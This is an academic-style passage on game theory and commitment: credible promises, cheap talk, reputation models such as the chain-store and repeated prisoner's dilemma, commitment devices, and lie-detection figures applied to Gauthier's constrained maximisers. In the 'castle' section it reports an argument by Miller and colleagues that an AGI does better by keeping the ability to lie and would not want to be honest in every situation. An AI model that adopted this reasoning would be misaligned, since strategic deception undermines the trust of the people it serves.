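The traveller wants the driver to believe him whether or not he is going to pay, so his promise is not self-signalling. Nor is it self-committing, because her belief gives him no reason to pay once he is in town. If she knows that he follows CDT and cares only about his own money, then k is zero for him, whatever it is for travellers in general, and she expects to lose $100 by going. He can add that he is honest, or that he gave up CDT last year, but a deceiver could say the same things without giving anything up.

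A person who follows CDT can still say things that others should believe. The driver has good reason to believe the same traveller when he tells her where his car has broken down, since he would not want her to look for him in the wrong place. She distrusts only his promise, because that is where their interests differ.

The hunters' case is harder to judge. If Artemis and Calliope both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag she gets 0, and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep her word, since she gets 9 instead of 8. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. The economist Robert Aumann concluded that her statement is not credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that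 talking would help a good deal. Talking would have to make Calliope very confident, because she should hunt stag only if she thinks the probability that Artemis will do so is above 7/8.

The same problem arises when people talk about their abilities. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a company called Rayco has to give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Rayco gains 1 if she has high ability and gets the demanding job, 3 if she has low ability and gets the easy one, and nothing if she gets the wrong job. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her, she can simply tell Rayco her ability. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to have high ability even if she doesn't. Rayco then has no reason to believe her claim, and should offer her the demanding job only if it already thought the probability that she had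 high ability was above 75%. If it starts at 50%, she gets the easy job. If she does have high ability, she then gets 0 instead of 2, and so loses out as an honest traveller does when there are too many deceivers.

When two parties' interests only partly conflict, what one says can still give the other a rough idea of the truth. Farrell and Rabin describe a variant of a model by Crawford and Sobel, in which Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she cannot handle. Suppose that ability is evenly spread between 0 and 100, and that Sally wants Rayco's estimate to be as close as possible to 10 points above her true ability. Rayco cannot take an exact figure at face value, because she would add 10 points to it, but it can interpret "low" as below 30 and "high" as above 30. Its estimates are then 15 and 65, the averages of those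 two ranges. If Sally's ability is 25, she would like an estimate of 35. She truthfully says "low", because saying "high" would raise the estimate to 65, which is further from 35 than 15 is.

Even when nobody has a reason to lie, a listener could treat every message as noise. The speaker would then have no reason to choose her words carefully, so ignoring her would be reasonable. Farrell and Rabin accept that this is logically consistent but find it absurd between people who share a language. They also remark that people seem to lie less, and question one another less, than game theory suggests they should. Both habits help a CDT deceiver, because honest speakers raise the proportion of promises that are true and trusting listeners may not calculate that proportion.

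Deceivers may need trusting listeners when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' decision in the Second World War to feint at Calais and attack Normandy. No rational attacker wants to reveal the true target, so a defender who understood this would ignore any announcement about it. In slides for an earlier version, Crawford (2001) observed that standard game theory has difficulty explaining lies like this because it assumes rational expectations, meaning roughly that players correctly anticipate how others will behave. The paper's model therefore includes some players whose strategic reasoning is limited. In some cases, rational players exploit them without being fooled themselves. In others, the rational players choose at random between strategies, which protects everyone from exploitation, including the players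 with limited reasoning.

### The castle

Being able to lie can also help someone whom nobody believes. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that has to defend a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. Only the AGI will find out which it is. The attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if he is very uncertain. Suppose these outcomes are worth 0, −10 and −2 to the AGI, respectively.

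Suppose first that the attacker knows the AGI can lie. The AGI would call the castle strong in either case, so he learns nothing from its announcement and raids the fields, which gives the AGI −2.

Now suppose the attacker knows that the AGI cannot lie, although it can refuse to speak. If the castle is strong, the AGI says so and he goes away. If the castle is weak, the AGI can admit this or stay silent. But the attacker knows it would have spoken if the castle had been strong, so he takes silence as a sign of weakness and destroys the castle.

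| | Strong castle | Weak castle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI known to be able to lie | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| AGI known to be unable to lie | 0 | −10 | −5 |

With these payoffs, the AGI is 3 points better off on average if the attacker knows it can lie. But if a raid lost the AGI 6 points instead of 2, being unable to lie would be better, with an average payoff of −5 rather than −6.

An honest agent can lose the option of staying silent through a process that Miller and colleagues call "unraveling". It requires that somebody with good news wants to share it. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which nobody does. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She would get 3 if Rayco hired her as a manager to choose between them, but only 2 if it hired her for the right task. Whichever task it is, she would rather not tell Rayco, so her refusal to answer does not reveal it.

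The attacker at the castle is not deceived either, since he correctly thinks the castle has a 50% chance of being weak. The AGI gains because the attacker learns nothing from what it says, whereas the traveller may die because the driver cannot rely on his promise. An agent that might face both situations should therefore be careful how it changes itself. Making itself keep its promises might help it in the desert if the driver could see the change, but making itself unable to say anything false would hurt it at the castle. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AGI would probably not want to be honest in every situation.

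They also imagine that people could, at some loss to themselves, cast a spell that everyone would recognise as forcing them to tell the truth. Anyone who did not use it before a first date or a criminal trial would then seem less trustworthy than if the spell did not exist. In the castle example, suppose the AGI could cast the spell after learning how strong the castle was, and would lose 1 by doing so. It would cast the spell in a strong castle, because losing 1 is better than losing 2 in a raid. The attacker would then infer that an AGI which had not cast the spell was in a weak castle, and would destroy it. The average result would be 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.5, so the AGI would do better to get rid of the spell before it learned anything about the castle.

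## Reputation and outside commitments

The traveller could cheat the driver he dealt with by text because they would never meet again and nobody else would hear about it. Suppose the drivers in that desert talk to one another and never pick up anyone who has cheated one of them. Paying now costs him $1,000. If he will break down there again with probability s, paying is also worth s × $1,000,000, because it makes the next driver willing to come. A CDT traveller therefore pays if s is above 0.1%. His theory, values and procedure have not changed, but paying now has an effect he cares about.

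Much ordinary trade works like this. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) remark that one may trust a watch from a jewellery store but not one from a subway platform. The jeweller presumably hopes to sell more watches. But suppose everybody knows which sale will be his last and that he cares only about money. They will expect him to cheat on that sale whatever he has done before, which takes away his reason to be honest on the sale before it, and so on back to the first. Economists have shown that a little doubt about what he is like can prevent this. If his customers think he might be a committed type, meaning a player who follows a fixed pattern of conduct even when that is against his interest, he can profit by behaving like one.

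### The chain store

The best-known model of this kind comes from Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. A chain store, the incumbent, has a shop in each of several towns. In each town in turn, a different competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the incumbent either gives way or fights, for example by cutting its prices so far that both lose money. The payoffs in each town are:

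| | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant enters, incumbent gives way | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. If there is only one town, an incumbent that faces a new competitor does better to give way, which yields 0, than to fight, which yields −1. The entrant can work this out, so it enters. Like the traveller's promise to pay, a threat to fight is not credible, because whoever made it would do better not to carry it out when the time came.

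The economist Reinhard Selten argued that a chain store facing possible competitors in 20 towns, one town after another, would not fight any entrant if everyone knew its payoffs. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. Fighting in the second-last town cannot change that, so it gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. This result is called the chain-store paradox because one might expect the chain to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest.

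Kreps and Wilson add a small probability p that the incumbent is tough. A tough incumbent gets 0 from fighting and −1 from giving way, so it always fights and is the committed type in this model. Each entrant revises p based on what happened in earlier towns. With n towns left, including the present one, the entrant stays out when p is greater than bⁿ and enters when p is less than bⁿ. If p equals bⁿ, it stays out with probability 1/a.

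Suppose that b is 0.5, that p starts at 0.1, and that there are 20 towns:

| Towns left | bⁿ | Entrant's choice when p is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000001 | Stays out |
| 5 | 0.03125 | Stays out |
| 4 | 0.0625 | Stays out |
| 3 | 0.125 | Enters |

Each of the first 17 entrants thinks there is a 90% chance that the incumbent is ordinary and would lose money by fighting. They still stay out, because even an ordinary incumbent would probably fight. If it gave way once, all later entrants would know it was not tough and would enter. With a equal to 2, an ordinary incumbent that gave way in the first town would save 1 there and lose 2 in each of the next 16.

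With three towns left, the ordinary incumbent has less to protect and fights with a probability of only one third. It cannot do better by fighting for certain, because the next entrant would then learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. Nor can it plan never to fight, because a single fight would then convince everyone that it was tough, which would tempt it to fight. Including tough incumbents, the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. The entrant's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it enters.

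If the incumbent fights, the probability that it is tough rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. That equals b², so the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it enters and the incumbent fights again, the probability rises to 0.5, and the last entrant is also indifferent. If the last entrant enters, an ordinary incumbent always gives way.

How would an ordinary incumbent do if it really turned itself into one that always fights? With a equal to 2, and with every outcome valued by its original payoffs, its expected totals over the 20 towns are:

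| Incumbent | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, and everybody knows it | 0 |
| Ordinary, but entrants give a 10% chance that it is tough | 34 |
| Changed into a fighter, but entrants cannot see the change | 33.25 |
| Changed into a fighter, and entrants can see the change | 40 |

A secret change is worse than no change. It makes a difference only in the last town, where someone enters with 75% probability and the changed incumbent then loses 1 point by fighting. A visible change is worth 6 points more than acting tough, because it also keeps out the last three entrants. But the incumbent can get the other 34 points without changing itself.

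Even a little doubt about the incumbent produces this result if there are enough towns. When p is one in a thousand, entrants still stay out until nine towns are left. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that something similar can happen even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is ordinary, as long as they are not sure that the other entrants know it too.

This result also depends on other assumptions. Kreps and Wilson assume that entrants never treat fighting as a sign of weakness. Without this assumption, the game has other equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone). The incumbent must also care enough about the future. If it values each town at less than a third of the one before it (again with a equal to 2), an ordinary incumbent gives way as soon as anyone enters. If the incumbent repeatedly faces a single competitor that might also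 be tough, both may fight a long price war, each hoping the other will give in first.

### Imitating tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem with its last round. If two players know that they will play 100 rounds and that both care only about their own payoffs, backward reasoning leads them to defect in every round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers a player who thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

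Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the earlier sections makes mutual defection worth 0 to each player, mutual cooperation 1, defecting against a cooperator 2, and cooperating with a defector −1. Suppose Ruth is an ordinary payoff-maximiser, but the other player, Carl, thinks there is a 10% chance that she is a tit-for-tat player.

If Ruth defects after Carl has cooperated, he knows that she is not playing tit-for-tat, and they both defect from then on. She gets at most 2 from that point to the end of the game. If she keeps imitating tit-for-tat with n rounds left, the proof by Kreps and colleagues shows that she can expect at least 0.1 × (n − 2) − 6, which is more than 2 when n is greater than 82. So in a game of 1,000 rounds, Ruth behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 918. She may well do so for longer, since Kreps and colleagues give an example where their method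 allows for defection in the last 10 rounds but one would expect it only in the last.

Carl will mostly cooperate too. The number of rounds in which either of them defects has an upper limit that depends on Carl's initial doubt but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game they cooperate nearly all the time.

Only some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation. Suppose Carl thinks instead that Ruth might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates, and she has no doubts about him. Both then defect throughout. Carl will defect in the last round whatever Ruth is like, so she has no mutual cooperation to enjoy and defects too, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. The possibility that Ruth plays tit-for-tat prevents this because her move in one round would depend on Carl's move in the previous one, which gives him a reason to cooperate.

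Even if Carl knows that Ruth is not a tit-for-tat player, the two may cooperate if she is unsure whether he knows. She keeps up the act in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from their cooperation too.

### How much a reputation is worth

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of others. There is some fixed strategy he would choose if he could bind himself to it. If the others give some positive probability, however small, to his always following that strategy, and he cares enough about the future, then his average payoff in any equilibrium is at least nearly as high as if he had bound himself.

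Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, explains the reasoning with a firm that serves a new customer each day. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer buys an expensive or a cheap product without seeing which it chose:

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm's payoff is listed first. Low effort is better for the firm whatever the customer buys, so in a single sale the customer buys the cheap product and the firm gets 1. If sales go on forever and customers can see what the firm did on earlier days, the firm may get 2 a day by always working hard. But it may also get only 1 a day, because customers expect low effort and the firm has no reason to prove them wrong.

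Now suppose customers think there is some chance that the firm always works hard. In the simplest equilibria, where nobody chooses at random, the firm can convince them that it does by working hard on a day when they expect an ordinary firm not to. It loses at most one day's profit by doing this. If the firm values each day at 95% of the day before, its average payoff is at least 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

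The firm would earn even more with a reputation for less than perfect reliability. Customers buy the expensive product as long as the chance of high effort is above one half, so a firm that they believed to work hard just over half of the time would earn almost 2.5 a day.

Levine and Fudenberg note that their result has to change when players do not move at the same time, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. In the chain store game, for example, an incumbent that would fight a new entrant looks just like one that would give way, as long as nobody enters.

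### Experiments on imitation

The economists James Andreoni and John Miller tested the prisoner's dilemma model by changing how likely people were to meet a tit-for-tat player. In Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, each participant made 200 choices in one of four groups:

| Group | What its members played |
|---|---|
| Strangers | 200 separate one-round games |
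| Partners | 20 games of 10 rounds each |
| Computer50 | As Partners, but with a 50% chance in each game of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat |
| Computer0 | As Partners, but with a 0.1% chance of meeting the computer |

*Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) includes the results in a literature review. By the end of the session, more than 60% of first-round choices were cooperative in each of the three groups that played 10-round games. The cooperation rate stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last one. Among the Strangers, it was under 30% in the final 10 games. Over the whole experiment, cooperation was most common in Computer50 and least common among the Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between and did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount.

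This is roughly what we would expect if many people were imitating cooperative players. People cooperated more when they were more likely to meet a cooperative player, and almost all stopped when they had nothing more to gain. But some Strangers kept cooperating through 200 single games in which they could not build a reputation. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are "altruistic types", and that the reputations in the other groups were well deserved. If they are right, people who imitate cooperative players have real ones to imitate.

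Later experiments conflict on whether players learn to cooperate for longer. Andreoni and Miller found that pairs in the Partners and Computer50 groups did. Their first defection came on average before round 2 in the first game and after round 5 in the last. Selten and Stoecker had earlier found that players learned to defect sooner. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data from five experiments and confirmed that the evidence is mixed.

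Two of the experiments in their review are harder to reconcile with the theory. Cox and colleagues (2015) showed first movers how the other player had behaved in an earlier game. This should have removed the doubt on which a reputation depends, but cooperation increased. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. About 40% of them never defected first, even though this considerably reduced their payoffs. So some people cooperate for reasons other than building a reputation, and some who do build one may not reason as the model assumes. *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) tests versions of the theory that combine reputation with altruism, a sense of duty or a preference for efficient outcomes.

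The most direct way to tell imitators from the people they imitate is to ask what they would do in the last round. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) describes an experiment that did this with 180 participants. Chance decided after each round whether the game continued. In the main version, players gave one answer in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. The second player in each pair could also make her choice depend on what the first one did. If she would return cooperation in earlier rounds but not in the last, she must have been cooperating for the sake of later rounds. Pessimism about her partner cannot explain the change, because her answer applies only if he cooperates. If she would return cooperation in the last round too, she has some other motive. Reuben and Suetens found that most cooperation was for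 the sake of later rounds.

### When acting the part is not enough

In all of these models, imitation works only if other people have some doubt about the imitator. If everybody knows that the chain store has zero probability of being tough, its payoff falls from 34 to 0. Fighting would not help, because entrants certain that the store was ordinary would regard a fight as a mistake. An agent that everyone knows to follow CDT and care only about money is in the same position when the number of rounds is fixed. Some kinds of doubt do not help either. For example, Mailath points out that the firm gains nothing from customers who suspect it might always be lazy.

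Others must also be able to see what the agent does. If entrants never heard about fights in other towns, the incumbent would have no reason to fight. Often people see only evidence of an act. Mailath's customers may know only whether their meal was good, and hard work makes a good meal more likely without guaranteeing it. An ordinary restaurant can then slack occasionally and hope that its customers blame a bad meal on chance. They will eventually work out what kind of restaurant it is, and its reputation will disappear, but this can take so long that a patient owner still averages nearly 2 a day.

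Even perfect visibility does not help in the last round, because nothing follows that would make a sacrifice worthwhile. This is why the chain store gives way in the last town and Ruth defects in round 1,000. The hitchhiker's payment is hard to secure because the original story has only one round, which is also the last. Someone who needs an agent to make a sacrifice at the very end can rely on it only if the agent really is disposed to do so or has some other incentive.

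The problem is less severe if nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability d of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier sections, always cooperating is worth 2 / (1 − d), while defecting now is worth 3 + d / (1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if d is 0.5 or more. Two CDT agents can therefore keep cooperating even if each is certain that the other follows CDT. They could also keep defecting forever, since neither gains by cooperating alone. If one of them learns that the current round is the last, it will defect.

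### Changing the payoffs

An agent can also deal with the last round by an outside commitment, like the watch that the traveller could leave with the driver. The classic treatment is the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller might not believe a lie, so Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so he can show the seller the bet and truthfully say that he won't pay more.

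The bet must be impossible to cancel. Suppose the seller holds out for $17,000. Without the bet, the buyer would gain $3,000 by agreeing, so he could offer the third person $1,000 to cancel it. The third person gets nothing if there is no sale, and so has good reason to accept. A seller who foresees this will ignore the bet.

The chain store could use the same method. It could sign a contract to pay its customers 1.5 in any town where it does not fight an entrant. Giving way would then be worth −1.5 and fighting −1, so even an ordinary incumbent would fight in the last town. If the entrants knew about the contract and trusted the courts to enforce it, all 20 would stay out. The incumbent would get 40, as much as if it had visibly turned itself into a fighter, and it would never have to pay its customers.

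A contract works only if a court can tell whether someone has broken it and can make him pay enough to matter. If the traveller signed a contract to pay the driver $1,000 but had only a 50% chance of losing in court, the penalty would have to exceed $2,000 to make refusing worse than paying. The driver must also believe that she could find him and that he has the money. Schelling remarks that the right to be sued is valuable, because nobody would lend to a person or company that could not be sued.

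A deposit can work without a court, but only if the holder has a reason to give it back. The traveller's watch was worth $2,000 to him. If the driver could sell it for $1,500, she would rather keep it than exchange it for $1,000. A traveller who expected this would refuse to pay. A better deposit is worth a lot to him and little to anyone else, such as his late mother's ring, which might sell for $50. He would pay $1,000 to get it back, and she would gladly accept.

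The most drastic kind of commitment removes an option, as when an army burns the bridge behind it and cannot retreat. If the traveller's phone still worked, he could give his bank an order that he could not cancel, to send the driver $1,000 that evening, and he would have no decision left to make in town. This works only if the agent cannot get the option back and the other party learns that it is gone before she chooses. Schelling noted that people can protect themselves by being hard to reach, since a threat has no effect on someone who never receives it. Another danger is that both sides commit themselves at once. If the seller has made a bet of his own never to accept less than $18,000, no sale takes place, although both would have gained from one.

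Where none of this is possible, people can divide an exchange into small parts. A builder paid in ten instalments risks only a tenth of his money at any one time. Each side also has a reason to keep going as long as there is more to come, though the last instalment is still at risk.

A CDT agent can use any of these arrangements, and the other party needs to know much less about the agent than she would if she were relying on its reputation. The driver who holds the ring doesn't need to know whether the traveller is honest. She only has to believe that he would rather have the ring than $1,000 and will act accordingly, so it helps him if she is sure that he always does what is best for himself.

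## When others can partly tell who is sincere

If the traveller leaves his ring with the driver, she can ignore his character. If he has nothing to leave, she has to judge him by how he looks and sounds. David Gauthier, who argued that it pays to be trustworthy, calls people transparent if others can detect their dispositions with certainty, opaque if others cannot detect them at all, and translucent if others do better than chance but make mistakes. When travellers are translucent, the driver sometimes believes a liar and sometimes leaves an honest man behind. Whether a traveller should become honest then depends on how much more often she would believe him if he were honest.

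### The price of sincerity

Suppose a person gains a prize worth L if someone believes his promise. Keeping the promise costs him k, which he pays only if he gets the prize. The other person believes a sincere promise with probability q and a false one with probability p. Turning himself into someone who keeps such promises costs c, and he bears that cost even if nobody believes him. His options are worth:

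- Changing and promising sincerely: q(L − k) − c
- Promising falsely: pL

The agent does better by changing when q(L − k) − c > pL, or equivalently (q − p)L > qk + c. The left side is his expected gain from being believed more often, and the right side is what he expects to lose by changing. If c is zero, the condition becomes k/L < 1 − p/q. If the agent is opaque, p equals q, so (q − p)L is zero and he never does better by changing.

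For the hitchhiker, L is $1,000,000 and k is $1,000, so even very weak detection makes sincerity the better choice. If the driver believes 61% of sincere travellers and 60% of liars, sincerity is worth 0.61 × $999,000 = $609,390 and lying is worth $600,000. For most promises, k is a much larger share of L. If a house painter asks for $100 in advance and the work would cost him $60 in time and materials, sincerity is better only if p/q is below 0.4, so customers would have to believe honest painters more than two and a half times as often as dishonest ones.

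### How well people detect lies

The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Altogether 24,483 people had judged whether others were lying, in real time and without training or special aids. They correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, for an average of 54%, when guessing would have given 50%. Since they believed the other 53% of lies, q is 0.61 and p is 0.53. If changing is free, it therefore pays only when k is below about 13% of L. For a prize of $1,000 the expected values are:

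| Price of keeping the promise | Sincere promise | False promise |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $610 | $530 |
| $100 | $549 | $530 |
| $200 | $488 | $530 |
| $600 | $244 | $530 |

Becoming sincere would not be worth more than $80, even if keeping the promise cost nothing. With these figures, the hitchhiker should become sincere and the painter should only pretend to be.

These percentages come from experiments that differ from the traveller's situation. The liars often had little to lose, the judges usually could not check facts or ask around, and most of the statements concerned opinions or past events. A speaker can also make a promise sincerely and later change his mind, which someone good at spotting lies would not detect. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, which could lower both q and p. If both fall in the same proportion, the 13%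 limit does not change, because it depends only on their ratio.

The averages also don't show differences between speakers. In a second analysis, from 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, but that some people seem much more credible than others whether or not they are telling the truth. If people believe someone's promises 80% of the time when he is sincere and 75% when he is not, he should change himself only if keeping his word would take away less than about 6% of the prize's value.

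An impression this weak may not affect what a sensible listener does. The driver in the earlier example spends $100 on a trip for which an honest traveller will pay her $1,000, so she should go if there is more than a 10% chance that he is honest. Suppose 30% of stranded travellers are honest. By Bayes' rule, a traveller who seems honest has a 33% chance of being honest, and one who seems to be lying has a 26% chance, so she fetches both. Her impression changes her decision only if the share of honest travellers is between about 8.8% and 11.8%. She fetches everyone if the share is higher and no one if it is lower. In the sincerity condition, q and p therefore have to be the probabilities that the listener acts on the promise, and these may be equal even when she can tell the two kinds of traveller apart slightly better than chance.

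### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself at the time, so he always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) simplifies the definition, so that she cooperates if and only if cooperating gives her a higher expected value than mutual defection would.

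With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier sections, if a constrained maximiser thinks there is a 60% chance that the other player will cooperate, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. That is more than the 1 she would get from mutual defection, so she cooperates, even though defecting would be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If she thinks the chance is 40%, cooperating is worth 0.8, so she defects.

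Gauthier first assumes that everyone is transparent. Constrained maximisers then do as well as the UDT agents did when everyone could recognise the CDT agents. If constrained maximisers are a share r of the population, they average 1 + r and straightforward maximisers get 1, so being a constrained maximiser is better whenever there is at least one other to meet.

For translucent people, Gauthier adds two probabilities. Let m be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let e be the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who exploits her. In all other cases both players defect. The averages are then:

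- Constrained maximiser: 1 + rm − (1 − r)e
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2re

She gains 1 each time she achieves mutual cooperation and loses 1 each time someone exploits her, and he gains 2 each time he exploits someone. Being a constrained maximiser is better when m/e > 1 + 1/r. Gauthier's general inequality sets the payoff of a lone defector at 1 and that of his victim at 0. If mutual cooperation is worth x and mutual defection y, it reads:

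m/e > (1 − y)/(x − y) + ((1 − r)/r) × y/(x − y)

The first term is the gain from exploiting someone relative to the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from being exploited, which matters more when constrained maximisers are rare.

Suppose that m is 0.7 and e is 0.2, so m/e is 3.5:

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.52 | 1.32 |
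| 60% | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| 40% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 1.08 |

Above 40%, anyone who can choose should become a constrained maximiser, and each person who does makes the choice more attractive to the next. Below 40%, the reverse is true. At 20%, a constrained maximiser who kept trusting her judgement would average less than the 1 she could get from mutual defection, so by her own rule she would stop cooperating with anyone.

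Gauthier has therefore not shown that being a constrained maximiser is always advantageous. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, observes that Gauthier's argument works only if people can identify one another's dispositions accurately enough and a large enough share of them are already constrained maximisers. Gauthier supports both assumptions with informal remarks about what people are like. Sugden finds this somewhat strained, because the argument starts with perfectly rational players in an abstract game and ends with claims about real people.

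Gauthier also lets each person choose a disposition as though everyone else's were fixed. If everyone is choosing at the same time, each person needs to predict r. In the population above, if everyone expects r to be over 40%, they will all become constrained maximisers, and if everyone expects it to be lower, none of them will. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, concludes that Gauthier's argument fits a single rational person joining a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational people face each other, constrained maximisation results only under very demanding assumptions. Gauthier says that talk of choosing a disposition is only a device for asking which disposition is best to have. Mintoff considers this as a possible reply, but argues that the same difficulty returns because which disposition is best to have also depends on what dispositions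 the others have.

Even two transparent constrained maximisers may fail to cooperate. Each knows that the other will cooperate if she expects cooperation, but this gives neither a reason to expect it. Mintoff compares them to two people each waiting for the other to move first. Redefining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for some other property, such as being ready to return cooperation after seeing the other player cooperate. The hitchhiker avoids the problem because he moves second.

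Franssen also adds accidental exploitation to the model, as when one constrained maximiser cooperates with another who has misjudged her and so defects. In the game used here, including this possibility makes it easier to connect Gauthier's condition with what a player loses by being sincere. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Suppose each constrained maximiser judges strangers independently, trusts other constrained maximisers with probability q and straightforward ones with probability p, and cooperates with those she trusts. If r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, her average payoff is 1 + rq − (1 − r)p, and a straightforward maximiser's is 1 + 2rp. Being a constrained maximiser is therefore better when q/p > 1 + 1/r.

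If r is 1, this means q must be more than twice p, which is also the condition for sincerity when keeping a promise means giving up half of what the promise gains. In Bond and DePaulo's figures, q is only 1.15 times p. If people could judge dispositions no better than they detect lies, straightforward maximisers would do better in this game even if everyone else were a constrained maximiser.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

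People may be better at judging character than at spotting particular lies. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions commit people to acts that do not serve their interests at the time, and that others can partly see who has those emotions. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal a briefcase that is worth $200 to Jones. Jones could get it back by going to court, but would lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will not sue, and if Smith knows this, Smith will take the briefcase. If Smith instead expects Jones to sue out of anger, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will lose neither the briefcase nor the $300.

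Guilt can work the same way for promises. If the traveller would pay $5,000 to avoid the guilt of breaking his word, he does better by paying the driver $1,000, even by CDT's standard.

According to Frank, such feelings are useful because other people can notice them. They affect a person's face, voice and posture in ways that are hard to produce at will, so someone without a conscience has difficulty looking as though he had one. The signs are informative even if some people can fake them, as long as they are more common among people who have the feeling. If anyone could imitate the signs easily, imitators would become more common until nobody had a reason to pay attention to them.

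Frank did not expect dishonest people to disappear either, because checking a person's character takes effort. In the game above, suppose a cooperator can identify other cooperators and play only with them, but checking reduces her payoff by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5. If she instead plays with whoever comes along, she gets 2h on average, where h is the share of cooperators. When h is above 75%, she does better without checking, so defectors go unnoticed and get more than cooperators. When h is below 75%, cooperators check and avoid the defectors, who play with one another and get 1. If people imitate whoever is doing better, the population tends towards 75% cooperators.

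### Predicting who will cooperate

Frank tested part of this theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers met in groups of three and talked for about 30 minutes. Each then played a single prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. Players cooperated 73.7% of the time overall, 80.7% of the time when the other player had predicted cooperation, and 43.2% of the time when the other player had predicted defection.

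The players clearly knew something about one another, but their predictions were only slightly more accurate than predicting cooperation every time, because they rarely predicted defection. The percentages imply that they expected cooperation about 81% of the time and were right in about 76% of all cases. Always predicting cooperation would have been right in 73.7%.

The same percentages imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and 60% of those who defected. With these values for q and p, becoming sincere is worthwhile if keeping a promise means giving up less than about 33% of the prize, compared with 13% for lie detection. But q is only about 1.5 times p, and with 73.7% constrained maximisers in the game used here, Gauthier's condition requires it to be 2.36 times p. If constrained maximisers acted on predictions of this quality, they would average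 1.50 and straightforward maximisers 1.88. For constrained maximisers to do better, cooperating would have to reduce their own payoff by less than about 27% of what it added to the other player's, and in this game the reduction is 50%.

That calculation assumes that each player has one fixed disposition and cannot choose a partner. Someone who can walk away from a suspicious stranger and find another partner, as in Frank's theory, gains more from being recognisably honest. The experiment also does not show what the players had noticed. Three people who got on well might have become both more cooperative and more optimistic about one another without having read one another's character.

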